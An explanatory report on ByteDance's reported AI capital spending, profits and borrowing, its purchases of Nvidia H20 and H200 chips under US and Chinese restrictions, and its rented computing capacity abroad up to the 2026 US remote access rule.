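# ByteDance's AI capital spending, Nvidia chip purchases and in-house chips

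## How much does ByteDance plan to spend on AI, and why?

ByteDance is a private internet company in Beijing. It owns Douyin, the short-video app that brings in most of its revenue, and founded TikTok, Douyin's counterpart abroad. It also runs the news app Toutiao, the video editor CapCut, the cloud business Volcano Engine and the chatbot Doubao. It makes money mainly from advertising and from shopping inside the apps.

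The feeds and the chatbot both run on AI models. Each time someone swipes in Douyin, a model scores candidate videos against that person's past behaviour and picks the next one. Doubao generates its answers one word fragment at a time, and each fragment takes another pass through the model. AI accelerators, of which Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, do the arithmetic for these models far faster than ordinary processors. Companies need them for training, which creates a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users.

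Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Rent for someone else's data centre normally counts as a running cost, so a company can use a lot of computing power whose cost never appears in its capex.

ByteDance is not listed and publishes no accounts, so public figures for its capex come from outside analysts or from unnamed people who have seen internal plans and talked to reporters. The company has disputed some of these reports and has not responded to others.

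### The reported totals

The first widely quoted estimate of ByteDance's capital spending came from Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, which put the 2024 figure at 80 billion yuan, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent 100 billion yuan that year. The brokerage expected ByteDance to double its spending in 2025 and to spend 90 billion yuan of the total on computing power.

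In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year, with 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) going to chips in China and $6.8 billion going overseas. Verdict describes the amount for chips in China as double the previous year's. A ByteDance spokesperson replied, "The anonymously sourced information about our plan is incorrect" (Republic World, 2025). Within days, Reuters' *ByteDance plans US$20bil capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025) reported a much larger total, with about half going abroad. The version in the Malaysian newspaper The Star includes no response from ByteDance, but ARPU's newsletter item *ByteDance to Spend $20 Billion on AI in 2025* says the company disputed the report to Reuters. ByteDance probably replied after the first version was published.

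The Financial Times again reported the first figure for 2026, which was $23 billion, with more than half for advanced chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). In May, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the company had raised its planned spending by at least 25%, citing two people familiar with the matter. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was considering as much as $70 billion, more than double the previous figure. Another Bloomberg report, summarised in Outlook Business' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Eyes Record $20 Bn Loan for AI Expansion*, mentioned $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stay favourable.

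| Reported | Amount | Coverage | Basis | ByteDance's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80bn yuan ($11bn) in 2024; 160bn yuan forecast for 2025 | Capital spending in general | Zheshang Securities estimate, via Silicon UK | None known |
| 21 January 2025 | Over $12bn for 2025 | AI infrastructure | Unnamed sources, Financial Times via Republic World | Called it "incorrect" |
| 23 January 2025 | Over 150bn yuan ($20.6bn) for 2025 | Whole company, much of it AI | Two people, Reuters | No reply at first; a denial, according to ARPU |
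| 23 December 2025 | 160bn yuan ($23bn) for 2026; about 150bn yuan in 2025 | AI infrastructure | Two people, Financial Times via SiliconANGLE | None known |
| 9 May 2026 | Over 200bn yuan ($30bn) for 2026 | AI infrastructure | Two people, Feng | None known |
| 27 May 2026 | Up to $70bn for 2026 | Data centres and other AI infrastructure | Unnamed people, Bloomberg | None known |
| June 2026 | Possibly $100bn for 2027 | As above | Bloomberg via Outlook Business | None known |

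Press reports in September 2026 still gave $70 billion as the figure under discussion. The only newer figure is for substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reported that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on them by 2030.

### Why the totals disagree

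Most of these figures are plans. Only the 80 billion yuan for 2024 and the roughly 150 billion for 2025 describe money already or nearly spent. The 2025 figure matches the plan Reuters reported eleven months earlier, which is mildly reassuring, but both rest on anonymous sources and ByteDance apparently rejected the first.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported $12 billion for AI infrastructure and Reuters reported $20.6 billion for the whole company's capex, so both could have been roughly right. Later sources also sometimes relabel the figures. Saxena, in *China’s ByteDance to Spend $22 Billion on Tech in 2025*, notes that the Zheshang analysts did not work out how much of the total was for AI. But by September 2026, 丁 (2026) was describing their 80 billion yuan as AI capex in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, an article by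 the Chinese outlet Leida Finance on how ByteDance borrows.

The jump in May 2026 mostly reflects the difference between a minimum and a maximum. The South China Morning Post's sources described a plan to spend "more than" 200 billion yuan, while Bloomberg's described discussions of "as much as" $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan at that autumn's exchange rate. ByteDance could have budgeted the first amount while still debating the second. Bloomberg also called $70 billion more than double the 2025 total, but it is more than triple the Financial Times's 2025 figure of 150 billion yuan. Either Bloomberg's wording was loose or its sources use a broader definition of capex than the Financial Times's sources.

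One of the people who spoke to Feng attributed the increase to a growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. Higher memory prices raise spending without adding computing power, and nobody has reported how much of the extra 40 billion yuan is due to each. For 2026, "over 200 billion yuan" is the best-supported figure for ByteDance's planned spending, and $70 billion is an upper limit that the company may or may not have approved.

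### What capex leaves out

Even a correct capex figure would understate the computing power available to ByteDance, because the company rents most of its data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 facilities across China, building by building, and put the country's delivered capacity at over 24 gigawatts. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw; a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of that capacity, or nearly 5 gigawatts, and rents nearly all of it. No other company in China uses as much.

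This estimate comes from a model and deserves some caution. Everlyn and colleagues point out that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, so the capacity a fifth represents is also uncertain. 鞭牛士's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by the trade site DCD, reports that DCD asked ByteDance to comment on the estimate but includes no reply.

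A campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, shows how the split can work. The landlord is VNET, a data-centre company. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry in a research group's directory of large AI sites, puts the capital cost at $8.4 billion for 221 megawatts of computing equipment and describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". If ByteDance owns the chips, they count towards its capex, while the building counts towards VNET's and ByteDance pays rent for the space.

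In September 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was in talks with local providers to add 5 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity in Ulanqab, according to 鞭牛士. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, filling that capacity with AI servers would cost ByteDance and the providers a combined $190 billion to $230 billion or so. The talks must therefore concern several years of building, so this cost doesn't belong on top of the 2026 budget.

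### ByteDance beside its rivals

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Outlook Business. That is 77% more than in 2025, 丁 adds, and Microsoft accounts for about $190 billion of it. ByteDance's $70 billion would be just under a tenth of the four companies' total, and its $30 billion would be about 4%.

Whether ByteDance is gaining on the American companies depends on which of those two figures is used. By Zheshang's estimates, ByteDance spent about a quarter as much as Microsoft in 2024. That share would rise to more than a third if ByteDance spent $70 billion, but fall to about a sixth if it spent $30 billion.

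Inside China, too, the size of ByteDance's lead depends on whether it spends $70 billion or $30 billion a year. Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance the largest spender and count $20 billion of combined spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the second quarter of 2026, an average of about $6.7 billion each. ByteDance would average $17.5 billion a quarter at the higher figure, which is probably far more than any of the three spent, but $7.5 billion at the lower one, which may not exceed what the largest of them spent. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. ByteDance is unlisted and so not included, but spending of $70 billion would equal about half that total.

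### Profit and borrowing

Advertising and shopping pay for most of this spending. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported net income of about $40 billion for the first three quarters, citing people familiar with the accounts. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was covering much of the 2026 spending from its roughly $50 billion profit for 2025.

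In April 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai gave a very different account of 2025, reporting that net profit had fallen by more than 70% because of AI spending. From a 2024 profit of about $33 billion, that would leave under $10 billion. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, disputed the report. He said operating margins had slipped slightly in the second half, far less than the report implied, and blamed slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce and more investment in new businesses. According to 丁's paraphrase, he also said that revenue and profit both grew, excluding changes in the cost of preferred shares and staff options. That exclusion probably explains the difference between the figures. Such items can greatly reduce reported net profit without taking cash out of the business, so the 70% fall and the $50 billion profit may describe the same year under two definitions.

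The pressure on profit is easier to see in 2026. First-half net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion while revenue rose about 30%, three people told The Information (*ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*). TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) puts revenue at $120 billion. ByteDance's profit margin was therefore about 16.7%, compared with 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to figures that 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) compiles from The Information's reporting. ByteDance did not comment.

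Sales grew by about $28 billion over the year but profit shrank, so costs must have grown slightly more than sales. The Information's sources attribute this to AI. TikTok's expansion in e-commerce, which supplied much of the new revenue, presumably raised costs too.

Most of the cost of what ByteDance buys in 2026 will reduce profits in later years, because accountants spread a server's price over the years it is used. ByteDance has to pay the cash much sooner. If second-half profit matched the first half's, the company would earn $40 billion for the year, well short of a $70 billion outlay. The cash shortfall would be smaller than that difference, because depreciation on older equipment reduces profit without using cash.

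Borrowing can cover the rest. In June 2026 ByteDance opened talks with banks about a loan of roughly $20 billion. Bloomberg reported that by 3 September lenders had offered more than $30 billion and the company had settled on $29.6 billion, its largest loan from outside mainland China. The 2024 loan was for $10.8 billion. According to 丁, the new loan runs for three years, extendable to five, and Citigroup and JPMorgan are coordinating it. Interest starts at 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, compared with 0.85 points above it for ByteDance's earlier offshore borrowing.

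TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) notes that in early September the banks were still confirming their shares of the loan and nobody had signed. The loan's stated use is "general corporate purposes". The press has inferred that the money is for AI, which is reasonable given the timing. ByteDance has also raised cash by agreeing in March 2026 to sell the games studio Moonton to the Saudi company Savvy Games for more than $6 billion.

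### The reasons executives give

Reuters wrote in January 2025 that the spending would help ByteDance defend its lead in China, and Bloomberg wrote in May 2026 that the company wanted to lead the Chinese market and challenge the top American firms abroad. In their own 2026 remarks, ByteDance's executives argued for making AI the first priority and building models in-house, but they did not justify any particular amount of spending.

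Chief executive Liang Rubo told all staff on 6 August 2026 that ByteDance's three core businesses are AI, information platforms and transaction services, and that all three work by turning computation into intelligence. He hoped Doubao would become a "trunk" business, one that supports others as Douyin does. He also conceded that leading foreign language models had pulled further ahead in the first half of the year. *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* (李, 2026), from the newspaper National Business Daily, reports that ByteDance would accept a short-term lag and keep developing its own models. In June, the same newspaper had headlined an article with Liang's view that climbing the AI peak was the most important thing for ByteDance at present.

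Management gave one short answer about money at the August meeting. Asked about the return on large models, it said that it saw a big market and was not worried, but that "revenue is still important", according to 凤凰网科技's *字节召开全员会* (2026).

Zhang Yiming, the founder, has had no part in daily management since Liang succeeded him in 2021, but AI seems to be an exception. Since the second half of 2025 he has regularly joined reviews at Seed, the research team behind Doubao's models, according to *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (陈 and 阳, 2026). In the summer of 2026, while discussing distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), he told the team that ByteDance should be willing to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals". The gains he meant were places in model rankings.

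Demand is a more concrete reason to buy chips. Doubao's models handled over 180 trillion tokens (the word-fragments that models read and write) a day in June 2026, up from 120 billion in May 2024, according to *字节AI战略，变了* (黄, 2026). That is a 1,500-fold rise in two years. Monthly users grew far less, from nearly 60 million in November 2024 to 345 million in March 2026, so most of the growth must come from heavier use by each person and from business customers. Better chips and software keep cutting the computation needed for each token, so ByteDance does not necessarily need 1,500 times the hardware. But inference on this scale still requires many accelerators every day.

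It is much less clear whether users will pay. Doubao was free until 24 June 2026, when ByteDance added subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. Rhodium found that revenue from the AI labs of its 13 listed companies covers less than 8% of their 2026 capex. It put the annual recurring revenue of all China's AI models at about $10.7 billion, or 15% of ByteDance's $70 billion ceiling. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times, in remarks that Stan quotes, that these companies seem to be "running on a treadmill that's speeding up". Comparing AI revenue with capex is somewhat unfair to ByteDance, because its accelerators also choose videos and place advertisements, and the income from those uses is not counted as AI revenue. ByteDance has not disclosed how much the chips add to that income. It can at least afford to wait longer than most, since it was still making about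 $10 billion a quarter in profit in the second quarter of 2026, when Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow.

Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive at Seed, gave the fullest technical argument in December 2026. He said distillation would be the easiest way to get a strong model within months, but Seed had discussed it and decided against it. He expects the method to stop working because future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read, which leaves less for a rival to copy. He also thinks that adding trillions of tokens of distilled text to the last stage of training improves a model quickly but leaves the team unable to tell whether its own pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, was any good. Small models, he said, do well at everyday tasks but stop improving on rare ones, so further progress requires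 larger models.

Zhu's argument, as reported in Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*, includes no budget but suggests a large one. Larger models take more computation to train, and generating their training data takes more too. Seed estimates that leading foreign labs may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by other models, and that getting 100 trillion usable tokens of this kind may require generating 1,000 trillion. ByteDance's models already process 180 trillion tokens a day, which makes that amount more manageable, though the daily figure probably includes users' input, which costs less to process than text a model writes.

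The plan also concentrates the risk. ByteDance has chosen to put its resources into its own foundation model instead of spreading investments across other developers, according to *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026). Seed's managers admit that they clearly trail OpenAI and Anthropic, and that ByteDance could lose heavily if its own research fails to close the gap.

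## Which Nvidia chips could ByteDance buy for use in China?

Just over half of the AI spending that ByteDance planned for 2026 was for processors, but the United States limits which accelerators Nvidia may sell to China. Since 2025, China has also restricted which of the permitted chips its companies may import. The most important chips have been the H20, a weakened accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the much stronger H200. ByteDance bought H20s until the US government blocked them in April 2025, and it received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

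### How the US limit works

The US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets do the same, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

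Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. It rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion, for a TPP of 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for the H200, but that applies only when many of the numbers being processed are zero, and it doesn't count under the rules.) Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is about twice the H20's and less than a third of the H200's, needs a licence for China.

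BIS also sets lower limits that depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without them, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips. The H20 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. At that density, restrictions start at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 is just over 1% below that, so Nvidia clearly designed it with the limit in mind.

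### Why a weak chip suited inference

TPP takes no account of memory, where the H20 is much closer to the H200.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Data read from memory per second | 4.0 terabytes | 4.8 terabytes |

To generate each token of a chatbot's reply, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read them all but only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. The H200 reads them in 14.6 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 therefore generates text at more than 80% of the H200's speed, although it has only 15% of the computing power.

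The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 200 on the H200. Real systems also store and read each user's conversation, which puts more load on memory. Training involves far more arithmetic for each byte read, so the H200 is much better at it.

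In September 2025 the H20 sold for $10,000 to $12,000, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*. ByteDance's sources later put the H200 at around $20,000. At those prices, the H200 did arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20 for about twice the price, but the H20 offered more memory speed per dollar. Chinese buyers seem to have cared about memory. In early 2025 many of their H20 orders were for a version with the faster memory from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to a report by The Information that Chen cites in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*.

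### Washington's decisions

The chip controls began in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). At first they covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly all the computing power of the restricted chips. A year later the bureau dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which ended sales of both chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 and began taking orders for it in early 2024.

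In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 too. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or its speed of communication with other chips, neither of which TPP measures. Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20 in July, and President Trump agreed a deal for the company to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue. According to BNN Bloomberg, Nvidia had received some licences by late August but had not begun shipping, because it was still working out how to pay the government.

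Chinese companies were also waiting for the B30A, a planned Blackwell chip that one of Reuters' sources expected to be up to six times as powerful as the H20. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would instead allow sales of the older H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200. The chips, made in Taiwan, would incur a 25% US tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

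The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Financial Times reported that each could buy up to 100,000 H200s. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That total is roughly consistent with the press reports, which imply up to a million chips across the ten buyers. The committee's announcement names Alibaba and Tencent as approved buyers but does not mention ByteDance.

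On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping China licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October but expected to sell none in the next. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents the halt as a tougher line on China after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. That is possible, and the US government tightened its own policy the same week with the remote access rule on overseas data centres. But Nvidia also had a simpler reason to stop, because China was letting in very few of the chips Nvidia had already sent.

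### Beijing's decisions

In August 2025, weeks after the H20 became legal to sell again, Chinese authorities summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance, asked why they were buying it, and raised concerns about information security. Bloomberg's sources said regulators asked companies that month to halt new orders of Nvidia's AI chips, but Reuters reported in September that nobody had ordered them to stop. Both accounts may be accurate if officials made a strong request without issuing a formal ban.

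Chinese authorities then gave firmer orders. In mid-September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Later that month The Information, citing two ByteDance employees, reported that regulators had barred the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The reported ban did not cover existing data centres, so ByteDance could presumably keep using the Nvidia chips it already had there.

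Although Washington had approved the H200, Beijing had still not cleared any imports by May 2026, Feng reported. In July officials told ByteDance, Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. Companies would have to apply, stating how many chips they wanted and why, and the national total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. That explanation fits the H200, whose extra computing power helps most with training.

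Small batches of H200s arrived in August. The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Regulators told companies they could ship the processors to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

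Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $20,000 each, those chips would cost $12 billion, five times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. The gap may exist because Nvidia booked other sales earlier or has not yet counted some of the chips as sold. The estimate could also be too high. Nobody has reported how many of the chips belong to ByteDance.

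China may still allow companies to buy weaker Nvidia products. In September 2026, two people told Liu that the government might let some companies buy the RTX Pro 5500, a new chip for high-end professional computers (*China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*).

### What ByteDance bought

In the best-known estimate, published by the Financial Times in December 2024, the research firm Omdia put ByteDance's orders that year at about 230,000 Nvidia chips, including H20s. Omdia estimated that Tencent ordered about as many and that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Those orders made ByteDance one of Nvidia's largest customers worldwide, though many of its chips were far weaker than Microsoft's.

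In April 2025, the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported a much larger figure. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips and was selling some to rivals. Tencent had bought about 2 billion yuan worth in the first quarter, mostly H20s, and Alibaba had bought some too. At the prices Reuters later reported, Tencent's purchase would come to roughly 25,000 chips. Caijing also reported that ByteDance offered less than 10% of its computing power for sale, through its cloud business Volcano Engine. According to Chen, ByteDance called the report "untrue" without specifying which parts.

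The stockpile figure looks too high if it means H20s already delivered. It would equal more than a million H20s, worth five or six times as much as 230,000 of them, and about four fifths of Nvidia's sales to all of China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Chinese companies rushed to buy before the April restriction, ordering at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. But Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April, so many of the chips ordered never arrived. Caijing's sources may have included undelivered orders or several years of older purchases.

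ByteDance nevertheless bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, The Information reported in November. The report attributed the purchases to fear that Washington would cut off supply, as it had already done once that year. The Standard's summary of the report gives no unit count, and the ranking may include chips for use abroad.

The 10,000 H200s that arrived in 2026 are few compared with these purchases, but for training they have the arithmetic power of about 67,000 H20s. For inference limited by memory speed, they match only about 12,000.

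### The chip budgets

Two reports from December 2025 give the same figure, 85 billion yuan, for different years. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend that much on AI processors in 2026, out of a total AI budget of 160 billion yuan, according to Zhang and Xing's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. The figure came from unnamed sources, though The Standard attributes it to ByteDance itself. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance spent roughly 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025. It said the amount would rise to about 100 billion yuan in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, according to The American Bazaar, which notes that the budget could change.

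The 2026 figures can be reconciled because they cover different chips and rest on different assumptions about sales. The Financial Times's 85 billion yuan covers processors from any maker and assumes little access to the H200. Its sources said total capex could rise significantly if ByteDance could buy the chip freely. The South China Morning Post's 100 billion yuan is for Nvidia chips alone and assumes sales go ahead.

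The 2025 figure of 85 billion yuan, or about $12 billion, is more doubtful. Nvidia sold almost no H20s to China in the six months after the $4.6 billion quarter, so ByteDance cannot have received $12 billion of them there that year. The figure may have been a budget that ByteDance could not fully spend, or it may include chips for data centres abroad.

Even with sales permitted, the H200 would have taken only a small part of ByteDance's 2026 budget. The company planned a test order of 20,000 chips at about $20,000 each, according to the Financial Times's sources. That order would have cost $400 million, or about 2.8 billion yuan, just over 3% of the 85 billion yuan budget. The full US allowance of 100,000 chips would have cost about 14 billion yuan, and the 10,000 that reached ByteDance by August cost perhaps 1.4 billion. In May, while H200 imports were still blocked, Feng reported that ByteDance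 had moved a larger share of its budget to Chinese chips to reduce geopolitical risk and to meet Beijing's wishes.

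## What computing power does ByteDance use outside China?

In January 2025 the Financial Times and Reuters reported that ByteDance would spend about half of that year's budget abroad. Outside China, the company rents Nvidia accelerators from other companies, mainly in South-East Asia, and TikTok builds data centres to serve its own users. Renting let ByteDance legally use chips that it could not buy. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for most such rentals.

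### How renting works

Under US export controls, a supplier needs a licence to sell an advanced accelerator to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for use in a third country. Nvidia would therefore need a licence to sell ByteDance its best chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

Until November 2026, a company based outside China, say in Singapore, could buy the chips without a licence and install them in a country where Nvidia was free to sell. ByteDance then paid to use the servers, sent its code and data over the network, and got back a trained model or answers for its users. The chips never entered China, and ByteDance never owned them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company that put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres and sold the capacity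 to Chinese technology companies.

The legal basis was BIS's 2009 advice, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

TikTok's own data centres mostly store users' data and run the app close to the people who use it, often because foreign governments want the data kept in their country or region. They may also contain accelerators for ranking videos, but the announcements do not give a number.

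### The main sites

ByteDance's rented capacity is concentrated in Malaysia, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore. According to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Bridge Data Centres and DayOne own 35% of the capacity of South-East Asia's ten largest data-centre operators and are linked to China mainly through ByteDance. Bridge, which the American investment firm Bain Capital backs, is seeking a $6.6 billion loan for Malaysian facilities whose clients include ByteDance. The loan figure comes from Bloomberg, as summarised by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*.

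The most specific report about chips came from the Wall Street Journal in March 2026. Citing people familiar with the plans, it said ByteDance would use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company. The B200 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. By the US measure of computing power, 36,000 B200s equal about 82,000 H200s, eight times as many as ByteDance had received in China by August. It is not known how many of the B200s are running.

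| Place | Operator | Size or cost | Date | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance | 10bn ringgit ($2.1bn), plus 1.5bn ringgit for Johor data centres | June 2024 | AI hub | Announced by Malaysia's trade minister |
| Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s, over $2.5bn | March 2026 | AI research and services outside China | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| Malaysia | Bridge Data Centres | $6.6bn loan sought | November 2026 | Data centres for ByteDance and others | Reported by Bloomberg, via Faisal |
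| Thailand | TikTok | $8.8bn over five years | February 2025 | Data hosting | Announced |
| Thailand | TikTok | $25bn | Later | Data hosting | Reported |
| Finland | TikTok | €1bn, then a further $1.2bn | From April 2025 | European users' data | Announced |
| Brazil | TikTok and local partners | Over 200bn reais (about $38bn) | December 2025 | Data hosting | Announced |
| United States | Oracle | Not disclosed | Since 2022 | US users' data | Announced |

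These amounts can't simply be added together, because Bridge's loan pays for buildings that other tenants share, the Thai figures may overlap, and the larger projects will take many years. The Brazilian total alone exceeds the $30 billion that ByteDance had reportedly budgeted for AI worldwide in 2026.

Some of the money may come from ByteDance's $29.6 billion bank loan, which is reportedly for data centres in South-East Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. She writes that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of the loan.

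### Does ByteDance train models there?

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The report cited unnamed people with direct knowledge, and ByteDance is not known to have disputed it. The Aolani plan fits this account, because research was one of its stated purposes and 36,000 B200s are far more than most research projects need. Neither report identifies a ByteDance model trained abroad or gives the share of the company's training done there.

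The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Garcia Herrero cites the institute's figures as 23% for 2026 and 32% for 2027, and says South-East Asia accounts for two thirds of China's overseas rentals. The 2027 forecast predates the new US rule, so it indicates how much computing power China could lose. ByteDance's own share could be higher, because it has more overseas business than most Chinese AI companies, or lower, because it also occupies about a fifth of China's domestic data-centre capacity.

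### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two separate licence requirements.

Under one US export rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers TikTok's foreign subsidiaries because their parent, ByteDance, is in Beijing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case.

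The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the US measure of computing power. Dividing this by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips a Chinese customer can use without a licence. The Blackwell figures below are based on Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300 | About 54,000 to 60,000 | About 200 to 220 |

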